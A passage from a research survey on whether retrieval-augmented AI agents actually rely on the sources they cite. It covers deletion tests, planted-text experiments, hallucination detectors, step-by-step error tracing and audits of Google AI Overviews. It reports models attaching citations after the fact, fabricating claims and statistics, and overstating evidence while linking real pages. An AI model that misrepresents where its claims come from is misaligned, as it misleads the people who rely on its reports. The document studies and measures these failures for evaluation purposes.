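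Changing the page to 45 days shows which source the model follows when the page conflicts with its memory. Even a clear result doesn't establish which source the model used in the shop's original run, when both gave 30 days and either might have been enough to produce the answer.

### Removing parts of the context

A removal test can also help to find which of many passages mattered. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that deletes different combinations of sentences from the context and measures how likely the model is to give its original response each time. It then fits a linear formula:

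score ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the context and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that sentence contributed.

Redundant sources make it hard to measure how much each one matters. Suppose the returns page and a list of common questions both give 30 days, and the model needs only one of them. Let the score be 1 if it still answers "30 days" and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting either source alone leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter. If the software instead deletes each source at random half the time, the formula gives each a weight of 0.5, which is more sensible. But it then predicts a score of 1.25 with both sources and 0.25 with neither, when the true values are 1 and 0. The paper suggests testing the formula on deletions that weren't used to fit it.

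If the model also learned the 30-day rule in training, deleting documents doesn't change the answer and every weight is zero. The method can also miss indirect support. Once the agent has written "30 days from 3 May", the deadline of 2 June follows from that text, so deleting the returns page may hardly affect the date. The analysis takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response.

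Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify the claims that Qwen 7B had kept despite the altered passages. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a method ranks a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5, and ContextCite scored 0.507. ContextCite may still be useful for its intended purpose, which is to measure how much each part of the context contributes to a response, but the shop shouldn't use it to decide whether an answer came from memory.

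### Citations attached after the fact

Adding irrelevant text to a document can lead a model to cite that document. Wallat and colleagues took short statements, typically two to four tokens long, from the answers of Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for retrieval. They appended each statement to another document and asked the question again. The shop could similarly add just "30 days" to its delivery page. On that page, the phrase wouldn't be about returns, so the agent should still cite the returns page.

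When Command R+ repeated the original statement, it often cited the document altered to include the planted words. It did so 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control in which the model saw the same context without the planted words. With relevant but uncited passages, 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of citations followed the planted words on three Wikipedia-based datasets, compared with 2.9% on a set of web questions. The model, the planted text and the scoring all differed from those in the earlier study, so the lower rates don't show that models have improved.

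The control matters most for passages the model had already cited for another claim. The researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. A high rate after planting therefore doesn't show that the planted words worked. That rate was 79% to 90% counting any citation of the passage, and 11% to 20% counting only citations attached to the planted claim.

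In one example, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

Khan and Bhuyan think the model cited a source it didn't use, but acknowledge another interpretation. The planted words are in the cartoon passage, so the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. The article about Ledger was also still in the context, and the answer may well have come from it. The experiment therefore shows that a few matching words can change which passage the model cites, but not that the model answered from memory.

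Training an agent to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards based mainly on correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents also worked from fixed passages, whereas they normally search for their own.

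van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. Citing depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences.

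This suggests that the model may select citations through a process partly separate from the one that produces its answer. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, and they studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Some researchers try to detect whether a model relied on the documents by measuring what happens inside it, without changing facts in the documents. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages, and a feed-forward network processes the result. Researchers often treat attention as a sign that the model is using the documents and feed-forward activity as a sign that it is using memory.

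*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) describes the two scores used by ReDeEP, a detector from 2024. The document score measures how closely a generated token resembles the words in the context that certain attention heads focus on. The memory score measures how much certain feed-forward networks change the model's internal state. ReDeEP treats a token as suspicious when its document score is low and its memory score is high.

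LUMINA, their own detector, combines two different measurements for each token:

hallucination score = λ × memory use − (1 − λ) × document use

The constant λ sets the balance between document use and memory use. To measure document use, LUMINA replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and compares the model's next-token predictions under the two sets. If the probability of "30" barely changes when a page about gift cards replaces the returns page, document use is low. Memory use is high when the model's choice of token becomes final only in its later layers. An answer's score is the average over its tokens.

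Yeh and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.9 on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They also tested whether their measurements change as expected, for instance whether measured document use is higher when the model has documents. It was, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even a small average difference can be statistically significant, so these tests don't show that the measurements are accurate for a single claim.

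CORTEX, which Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, describe, can check answers from commercial models whose internal states are hidden. A separate open model reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each token, the software subtracts one internal state from the other:

Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents)

A classifier trained on labelled answers uses this difference to estimate whether the token is a hallucination. It also accounts for information that reaches a token through earlier words, as when "2 June" follows from "30 days". CORTEX detected hallucinated tokens better than five other methods on RAGTruth questions and HalluRAG. But it measures how the documents affect the open model's reading of the answer, so it can't show whether the commercial model relied on them when writing it.

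A more general problem is that researchers score these detectors against labels for hallucination, not for reliance on the documents. If the model answers "30 days" from memory and the page gives the same figure, the claim is labelled "supported", and a detector that flags it loses points. High scores therefore don't show that a detector can tell claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from documents. Dassen et al. (2026, *FACTUM*) also dispute the assumption that feed-forward activity is a bad sign. In their experiments, strong activity helped models cite correctly.

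### Why good scores may not carry over

When Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP on the long documents of TRIVIA+, its F1 score was much lower than on RAGTruth.

| Model inside ReDeEP | F1 on RAGTruth | F1 on TRIVIA+ | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.630 | 0.535 | 0.737 | 0.593 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.612 | 0.531 | 0.727 | 0.600 |

On TRIVIA+, ReDeEP barely beat the F1 of 0.52 that comes from flagging every answer. Part of the reason is that it ran out of memory on 14% of the answers with the 7B model and 22% with the 13B model, and Chen and colleagues kept these answers in the results with a default score of 0.5. ReDeEP stores a table of attention between all pairs of tokens, which grows with the square of the text's length, and these answers needed more than the graphics card's 95 GB of memory.

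The missing answers probably don't explain the whole decline. If the default scores were no better than guesses, they would lower the 7B model's AUROC from 0.737 to about 0.68, but it fell to 0.593.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, offer another explanation, which is that a detector can score well on RAGTruth by telling its tasks apart. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and descriptions written from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every description, whatever it says, has an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. Within each task, one version scored only 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395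 on descriptions.

ReDeEP may therefore have done well on RAGTruth largely by recognizing the type of task. TRIVIA+ contains only questions, so that shortcut doesn't work there.

Settings tuned on one dataset also failed on another. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on Dolly, but 0.50 when they tuned it on RAGTruth. Other detectors, including simple classifiers trained on internal states, also fell close to chance when moved from RAGTruth to another dataset. The study didn't include LUMINA or CORTEX, but the shop would still need to test either of them on its own labelled traces before trusting their scores.

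The best signal in the study by Abbas and colleagues was too weak to act on, and it mostly reflected what the model had learned rather than what it had used to answer. They compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and reached an average AUROC of 0.79. On Qwen 7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the software had to check every number in the answer. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory.

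The alteration test needs only the input and the answer, so the shop can run it on any model whose prompts it controls, including the many commercial models that don't expose their internal states.

### When reliance matters and when support is enough

A customer who asks how long they have to return shoes only needs an answer that the shop's documents support. The returns page states the shop's rule, so it confirms the answer wherever the model got it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce, but this seems too strong, because a reader who remembers a date can still confirm it in an encyclopedia.

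Reliance matters to the shop because its rules change. An agent that answers "30 days" from memory will have perfect support scores as long as the page gives that figure, but if the shop cuts the period to 14 days, the agent may keep promising 30. The alteration test can reveal this risk beforehand. The shop should test with the planned value of 14 days instead of 45, since the model may be more likely to repeat one figure than the other. If the shop alters the page and 4 of 50 randomly chosen answers still give 30 days, the rate is 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 19%.

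Reliance also matters when a cited rule is supposed to be the reason for a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) studied this in legal reasoning with seven open models. When required to name the legal authority behind a verdict, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of outputs. But when the researchers kept the facts the same and asked about a different legal provision or issue, the verdict changed only 30% to 77% of the time in cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

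Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because two provisions can lead to the same outcome. Sadhu and colleagues therefore consider it a cleaner test to use cases where the correct verdicts differ. The shop can apply the same idea when its agent says it refused a return because "sale items have a 14-day limit", by deleting that rule from the passages and running the agent again. If the agent still refuses, the rule may not have been its reason, or it may have had another sufficient reason, such as a note in the order record that the shoes were worn.

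## Finding the step at which an agent left its sources

So far the shop's agent has written its replies directly from the retrieved passages. Agents that research longer questions usually summarize the passages first and write from the summaries, so a mistake in a summary can reach the customer beside a link to a real page.

### A reply that passes through two summaries

Suppose a customer asks about the return rules for every item in a large order. A searcher finds and summarizes pages, and a researcher combines several summaries into notes with citations. A main agent, often called the orchestrator, assigns the work and writes the final answer from the notes. Each component makes its own calls to a language model, and the main agent may never receive the original pages.

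| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Returns page | "You can return shoes within 30 days of delivery. We refund returns as store credit." |
| Search summary | "Shoes: 30 days from delivery, refunded as store credit." |
| Research note | "Customers can return shoes within 30 days for a refund to their card (source: returns page)." |
| Final answer | "You have 30 days to return your shoes, and the shop will refund your card (source: returns page)." |

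The final answer matches the note, so a checker that compares only those two texts will pass it. A checker that compares the answer with the returns page will catch the false promise, but the result won't show which step introduced it. The shop needs to know which step it was, because rewriting the main agent's prompt won't fix the notes.

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) measured how often claims kept their meaning when five language-model calls in a row each summarized them for the next. They used claims that a fact-checking dataset could neither confirm nor refute. When the same small model made all five calls, 74.7% of the claims kept their meaning after the first call and 62.7% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. More than half of that fall came at the step where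 Mistral 7B took over, so it may be due more to that model than to mixing models.

In the one-model chains, over 96% of the claims stayed equivalent when the models passed each one on as a structured record with its source and support status. But the record also had a separate field for the claim, which may simply have encouraged the models to copy it.

A summary can also omit a model's judgement that the evidence is weak. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models sets of invented web pages that all repeated a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the evidence correctly in 97 of 100 cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary cut this to 3. An ordinary support check would pass all of these answers, because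 every page contains the claim.

### Testing one step against its own inputs

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a method for finding the responsible step. It compares a sentence with the material that the step received, and assumes for the moment that this material is right. This is easier than comparing the sentence with hundreds of full pages. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first sets aside sentences that need no citation, such as transitions. The rest go through these tests:

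1. The judge copies out every passage in the step's inputs that supports the sentence. Software checks that the passages really appear there word for word, and the judge checks that together they support the whole sentence. If they don't, the error is a hallucination.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage, drops the passages that have none, and tests support again. If the remaining passages are not enough, the error is reliance on uncited input.
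3. The judge looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. If there are some, the software keeps only the passages whose citations all reappear with the sentence, and the judge tests support once more. If this fails, the error is insufficient citations.

Here is how each error might look in the shop's final answer.

| Error | What the main agent received | What it wrote |
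|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Refunds are store credit" (returns page) | "The shop will refund your card" (returns page) |
| Reliance on uncited input | "Every branch accepts returns", with no source | "Every branch accepts returns" (returns page) |
| Uncited output | "30 days from delivery" (returns page) | "You have 30 days from delivery", with no source |
| Insufficient citations | "30 days from delivery" (returns page) and "delivered on 3 May" (order record) | "Return the shoes by 2 June" (returns page) |

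A hallucination here is a sentence that the step's inputs don't support, even if the original pages do. In one case, the main agent added details that weren't in its inputs, though the article it cited discussed some of them. The article may have been in the model's training data.

Each sentence is labeled with only the first error that the tests find, so a sentence that is both invented and uncited counts as a hallucination. Only sentences that the inputs support can count as citation errors.

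### Tracing an error back from the final report

Tracing starts by checking the final report against the page texts in the stored trace to find sentences that need a citation but aren't supported by any cited page. Citation recall is the share of sentences that pass this check.

For each failed sentence, the software runs the four tests on the step that produced it. If that step passes, it traces the supporting passages back to the steps that produced them and tests those. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original page.

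In the shop's example, the returns page does not support the promise to refund the card. The research note, which contains the same promise and citation, does support it. The search summary lists store credit instead and so does not support the note, which means the researcher hallucinated the card refund.

Real errors can be harder to recognize because later steps make them vaguer. In one run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a computing cluster on a schedule and cited Google's documentation, which doesn't contain the commands it gave. The main agent then shortened the procedure to a general statement that the service offers such scheduling, and kept the link.

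The method can miss errors that build up gradually. Suppose the page reads "we refund returns as store credit", the summary reads "the shop refunds returns", and the note reads "customers get their money back". Each text seems to follow from the one before, so every test may pass even though the note contradicts the page. The tracing then reaches the page without finding the step that caused the error.

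To validate the tests, Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences and a third settle disagreements. Kappa between the first two was 0.71. The method matched the final labels for 76% of the sentences (95% Wilson interval 63% to 86%; kappa 0.62). It also agreed with people about the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

These figures describe a single round of tests. Tracing an error back two steps takes two correct results in a row. If each result were independently correct 76% of the time, both would be correct about 58% of the time. A false alarm at the main agent also ends the search there and hides any earlier mistake. *AgentHallu* (2026) offers a larger test for methods of this kind. It has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, and the task is to identify the step responsible for a hallucination.

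### Which steps make the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems that led a public leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. They sampled up to ten sentences per component for each of 20 research questions. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with an error.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
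| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0% (several pages at once) | 0.9% (one page) | 14.9% (one page) |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft report | No such step | 61.6% | No such step |
| Main agent | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that summarized a single page produced far fewer errors than most others. The test accounts for part of this gap, because a single-page summary automatically gets that page as its citation and so can't have a citation error. But AI-Q's search summaries also got their citations automatically, and 62% of their sentences failed. The choice of model can't be the only other cause, because TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout and its error rate still rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50.0% for research notes.

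In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors were traced to the main agent and 14.8% to the researcher, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached a report, while the main agent's text goes straight into it. Tracing also starts at the main agent, so if both got a sentence wrong, the error is counted as the main agent's.

About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, as were 30% of those that arose at the main agent. The rest were citation errors, where the claim was in the main agent's inputs but a reader couldn't confirm it from the links. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the final errors arose at the main agent, and nearly all of these were citation errors. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited its internal notes, which readers can't open.

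In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, all the final errors arose at the main agent, and 95% were hallucinations, often exact statistics that the cited source didn't contain. Only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support, yet its reports were competitive with MS-Agent's on a general measure of report quality. Its main agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 that the other two systems used. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this explains the hallucinations, but they didn't test this by swapping models within one system.

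These results come from 20 questions, three open-source systems and one judge model, and people checked the judge's labels only for AI-Q. The sampled sentences are clustered by report, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 110 to 200 independent samples per component.

### Two repairs

Based on the error rates, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, each separately, on 50 questions. The first gave the main agent the extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. The second added an instruction to the main agent's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". Citation precision in the table is the share of citations that help support their sentence.

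| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources and left report quality about the same, but the gains in recall are uncertain. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so if the runs were independent, a gain of 5 points would be only about one standard error of the difference. Because the runs used the same questions, a paired comparison could be more precise, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report one.

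After the instruction was added, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of errors. Citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60% of the main agent's errors, so other kinds of citation error must have made up a larger share. The main agent apparently added more links, but not always the ones it needed.

### How much of each source the agent sees

Extracts help only if they contain the relevant text. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that ran on a laptop and wrote briefs on 63 research questions. Each question came from a real paper, whose references counted as the right sources. The model received the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. Half of the runs used the right sources, and the rest used whatever the model's search had found.

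The experiment separates two measures:

faithfulness = cited claims that the cited source supports / all cited claims

citation recall = right sources cited / all right sources

Here citation recall is measured over sources, whereas Hirsch and colleagues use the term for a share of sentences. Citation precision is likewise the share of cited sources that are correct.

| Measure | Sources | 400 characters | 1,500 characters |
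|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Found by search | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | Right sources supplied | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Citation recall | Found by search | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Citation recall | Right sources supplied | 0.63 | 0.60 |

With longer extracts, the cited sources supported more of the claims, but the model didn't cite more of the right sources. The search found only 43% of the right papers, and the model cited more than 90% of those, which gives a recall of about 0.40. Chaganti multiplies faithfulness by recall to get "trustworthy coverage", which rose only from 0.18 to 0.22 with sources found by search. Repairing the finished briefs didn't help much either, because dropping or rewriting weak claims raised faithfulness but lowered recall, much as deleting claims did in the repair study described earlier.

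For the shop, low faithfulness would be a reason to show the model more of each page, and low recall would be a reason to improve the search. Chaganti tested only the first remedy, on one small model with one random seed. The first few hundred characters of a paper are mostly its title and abstract, so the benefit may come from reading past the abstract rather than from the amount of text. No person checked the labels. A second automatic checker agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.50), but it found a similar rise.

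Commercial agents also open few of the pages they cite. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search-result snippets with a median length of 585 characters, close in length to the short extracts in Chaganti's experiment.

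The main concern is claims that are stronger than the evidence as a whole, even if a cited page supports them. For example, an agent might turn a result from one setting into a general rule. An automatic judge rated 29% of Luna's claims and 61% of Sonnet 5's as materially overstated. Supplying the full text of the cited pages and instructions to match each claim to its evidence cut these shares to 12% and 25%. Either change alone helped much less. The rates are rough, since a person who scored 73 claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

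### Citations in reports by commercial models

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined only the last step, between the final report and the cited page. They tested 14 models, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But only 39% to 77% of the citations passed a "Fact Check", which tests whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. So a reader who clicks a link and finds a relevant page can easily be misled into thinking that it supports the claim.

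Longer searches made this worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, but they didn't test the intermediate steps, so it's unclear whether the models misread pages, mixed up notes or attached the wrong links.

The test itself may have caused some of the failures. When a passage ended with a citation, the software applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model didn't mean to attribute to that page. The software also fetched the pages again instead of using the text the model had read. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate the judge.

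In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the steps of five commercial research agents from what the web interfaces show. They distinguished fabricated claims, which nothing in the recorded run supports, from misattributed claims, which the cited page doesn't support but another retrieved page does. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims were fabricated, and 7% to 13% were misattributed. Zhan and colleagues chose the 100 questions to provoke errors, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

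Misattribution is easy to overlook because agents don't cite most of the pages they retrieve. In real conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of its search results and Claude 19.9%, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). If the linked page doesn't support a claim, a page the agent retrieved but didn't cite may support it, and then the shop needs to correct only the link.

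In the runs by Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors arose in the first third of the run. This doesn't conflict with the finding that most of AI-Q's final errors arose at the main agent. Errors that spread tend to occur early, because an error near the end of a run has few later steps to affect.

### Which links to check first

The shop should start with the final answer, because that is what the customer reads, and trace only the sentences that fail:

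1. Compare each final sentence with the stored text of the pages it cites. This catches gradual changes in meaning that tests of single steps can miss.
2. If a sentence fails, look up whether the agent opened the cited page and how much of it the model received. This needs no judge, and it may show that the model saw only a snippet.
3. Search the other retrieved pages and tool results for support. If one of them supports the sentence, the citation is wrong or missing, and the notes will show whether the main agent received the right one.
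4. If nothing retrieved supports the sentence, compare it with the notes that the main agent received. If they don't contain the claim, it arose in the last step.
5. If the notes do contain it, compare them with the search summaries, and then the summaries with the pages. Summaries that combine several pages deserve attention before those of a single page.

An automatic judge can do most of this, but people should check a sample of its results before anyone rewrites a component. The shop should also test some randomly chosen notes, including those behind good answers, because a new main agent might repeat mistakes that the old one left out. In AI-Q, about 71% of the researcher's sampled sentences had an error.

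## Audits of deployed systems

A company can inspect its own agent's traces, but a journalist, regulator or researcher testing the agent sees only its replies and their links. Outsiders have audited several commercial products with this limited access, and their results vary widely. Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, put the share of unsupported statements at 11% and 43%.

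### What outsiders can measure

An outsider can ask questions with known answers and grade the replies. They can also open the links in each reply and check whether the pages support what it states.

Outside auditors can't see what the system retrieved, so they can't tell whether a claim missing from every cited page came from an uncited page, a database or the model's training. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found only 48% of the claims in their climate category consistent with the cited pages. Most of these searches were about the weather, and Google takes its temperatures and forecasts from structured data feeds, not from the text of those pages. An outside audit therefore measures only whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether anything the system retrieved does.

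Outsiders usually can't test whether an answer relied on a particular page, but they can if they publish the page themselves. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article from April 2026 carried by the Miami Herald, describes one such case. The journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters. A day later, Google named Germain as the leading competitor. No other page contained this claim, so the answer must have depended on the post.

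Outsiders also have no log of real searches to sample from, so an audit's error rate applies only to the kind of questions it used. They also have to save every answer, because repeating a search may produce different text. When Xu and colleagues repeated searches on different days, only 0.06% of the pairs of successive overviews had identical text.

### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%). A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages its overview cited.

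| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Supported |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | Supported |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Unsupported |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Unsupported |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Unsupported |

In total, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported: 7.0% were absent from the sources and 4.1% were contradicted or in conflict. Xu and colleagues quote Google as saying that its overviews generally don't hallucinate in the way other language-model products might.

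The rate of unsupported claims depends on how "Vague" and "Ambiguous" claims are counted. "Vague" includes claims that the page does not entail. In one example from the prompt, the claim is that a phone has an improved camera system, the page mentions only "several hardware upgrades", and the expected answer is "Vague". Counting "Vague" claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%. Counting "Ambiguous" claims as supported, because at least one page backs them, would lower it to 9.6%.

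The result looks much worse when measured per overview, since only 41.9% of overviews had every claim supported. If errors were independent, that figure would be only about 22% with 13 claims per overview, so the errors must cluster in some of the overviews.

Some of the errors may come from the checking software rather than from Google. The software didn't read social media and video pages, but it still judged the claims in overviews that cited them. If those pages supported every such claim labelled "Incorrect" or "Omitted", the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%.

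### How much 20 checked verdicts can show

Xu and colleagues had two people check each step. For the first step, they reviewed 1,379 claims from 100 randomly chosen overviews. Only 24 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about 17% of those in the overviews. If the missed facts were supported as often as the others, leaving them out doesn't change the overall rate of unsupported claims. If 30% of them were unsupported, that rate would be about 14%.

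For the second step, the two people relabelled 20 verdicts of each kind, and their final labels matched the model's on 98 of the 100. One mistake was among the "Clear" verdicts and one among the "Vague" ones. Xu and colleagues describe both as too generous but don't give the correct labels. Every label less favourable than "Vague" counts as unsupported, so the "Vague" verdict should have been one of those. The correct label for the "Clear" verdict may also have been an unsupported one, or it may have been "Vague", which still counts as supported.

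That one verdict makes a large difference because "Clear" covers 84.6% of all claims.

| If the mistaken "Clear" verdict should have been | "Clear" verdicts that hide an unsupported claim | 95% Wilson interval | Missed errors, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 1 of 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.8% to 20% |
| "Vague" | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 14% |

The best estimate of the unsupported rate is about 15.5% in the first case and 11.3% in the second, but the sample is also consistent with 31% and 25%, respectively. False alarms add much less uncertainty. The human reviewers accepted all 60 of the "Ambiguous", "Incorrect" and "Omitted" verdicts, and these labels cover so few claims that even a 16% error rate among them would lower the unsupported rate by less than two percentage points. Checking more "Clear" verdicts would have reduced the uncertainty most. If a check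 of 300 had found no unsupported claims, the missed errors would amount to less than about 1% of all claims.

The two people also judged each claim against the pages that the model had matched to it, so both they and the model could have missed a contradiction on another cited page. This may partly explain why their kappa of 0.94 is far above what trained annotators usually reach on this task.

### Health questions

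Agnoli and colleagues tested the same product with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics let them grade the answers. They sent the questions to Google on 16–18 September 2026, and Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

The audit treated each paragraph or bullet as one statement. HallOumi, an open classifier from the startup Oumi, judged whether the pages attached to that statement alone supported it.

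| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and judged supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited and judged unsupported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Undecided, because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

HallOumi therefore rated 47.1% of the statements it could score as supported. The correction described earlier raises this to 56.7%. If uncited factual statements also count as unsupported, only about 40% of all factual statements were supported by a cited page.

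GPT-4.1 awarded the overviews 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points came from missing content rather than false statements. But for 2,065 questions, the rubric included a specific inaccurate or harmful statement that physicians had expected and that the overview should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions contained one.

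Support had almost no correlation with accuracy and completeness (rank correlation 0.01). Overviews with and without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness combined, at 39.2% and 40.4% respectively.

This is good evidence that the shop shouldn't use a support score as a substitute for checking correctness, but weaker evidence that the sources had no effect on the answers. A support check can't detect missing content, which accounted for most of the points the overviews lost. Each overview also had only about four scorable statements, and HallOumi disagreed with people on 19% of statements. This noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the overviews may draw mainly on what the model learned in training, or that Google may add citations afterwards, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

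### Why one audit found 11% and the other 43%

The two audits' results differ by 32 percentage points. The gap is still about 20 points at the favourable end of the 95% interval for the health questions, which is 68.6% of statements supported. The audits' designs differ in at least six ways.

| | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mostly one to three words | Median of 31 words |
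| Unit | Single claim | Whole paragraph or bullet |
| Pages checked | Every page the overview cites | Only the pages attached to the statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast, slightly generous | HallOumi, too strict, then corrected |
| Advice to the reader | Left out | Included |
| Unreadable pages | Claim stays in and usually fails | Statement drops out unless another page supports it |

The health topic is probably not the main reason. Among the trending searches, health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8%. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews, and a trending health search may be about a news story rather than a patient's problem.

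Difficulty explains some of the 32-point gap. HallOumi passed 52.2% of statements for the health questions with the shortest rubrics and 46.3% for those with the longest. For short questions asked in a single message, the share was 49.9%. These differences are small compared with the gap, but even the easiest HealthBench question requires more than looking up the date of a sports event.

Whether an audit scores claims or whole statements could matter much more. The health overviews averaged 283 words and seven statements. That is about 40 words per statement, enough for perhaps four claims. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, and the claims are independent, all four are supported 0.89⁴ = 63% of the time, which is close to 56.7%. The real effect is smaller because errors cluster, and because Agnoli and colleagues counted a statement as supported if at least half of its factual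 sentences were.

Checking each statement only against the page attached to it also lowers the rate, because a statement fails even if the page that supports it is linked in the next bullet. Neither audit measured how often this happens, but Zhan and colleagues found misattributed claims in commercial research agents, which suggests that it isn't rare.

The two audits treat advice differently. Xu and colleagues told their model not to extract instructions or recommendations. Agnoli and colleagues include advice in their example of an unsupported statement. A parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues' audit would probably have skipped this sentence, although this kind of error could do harm.

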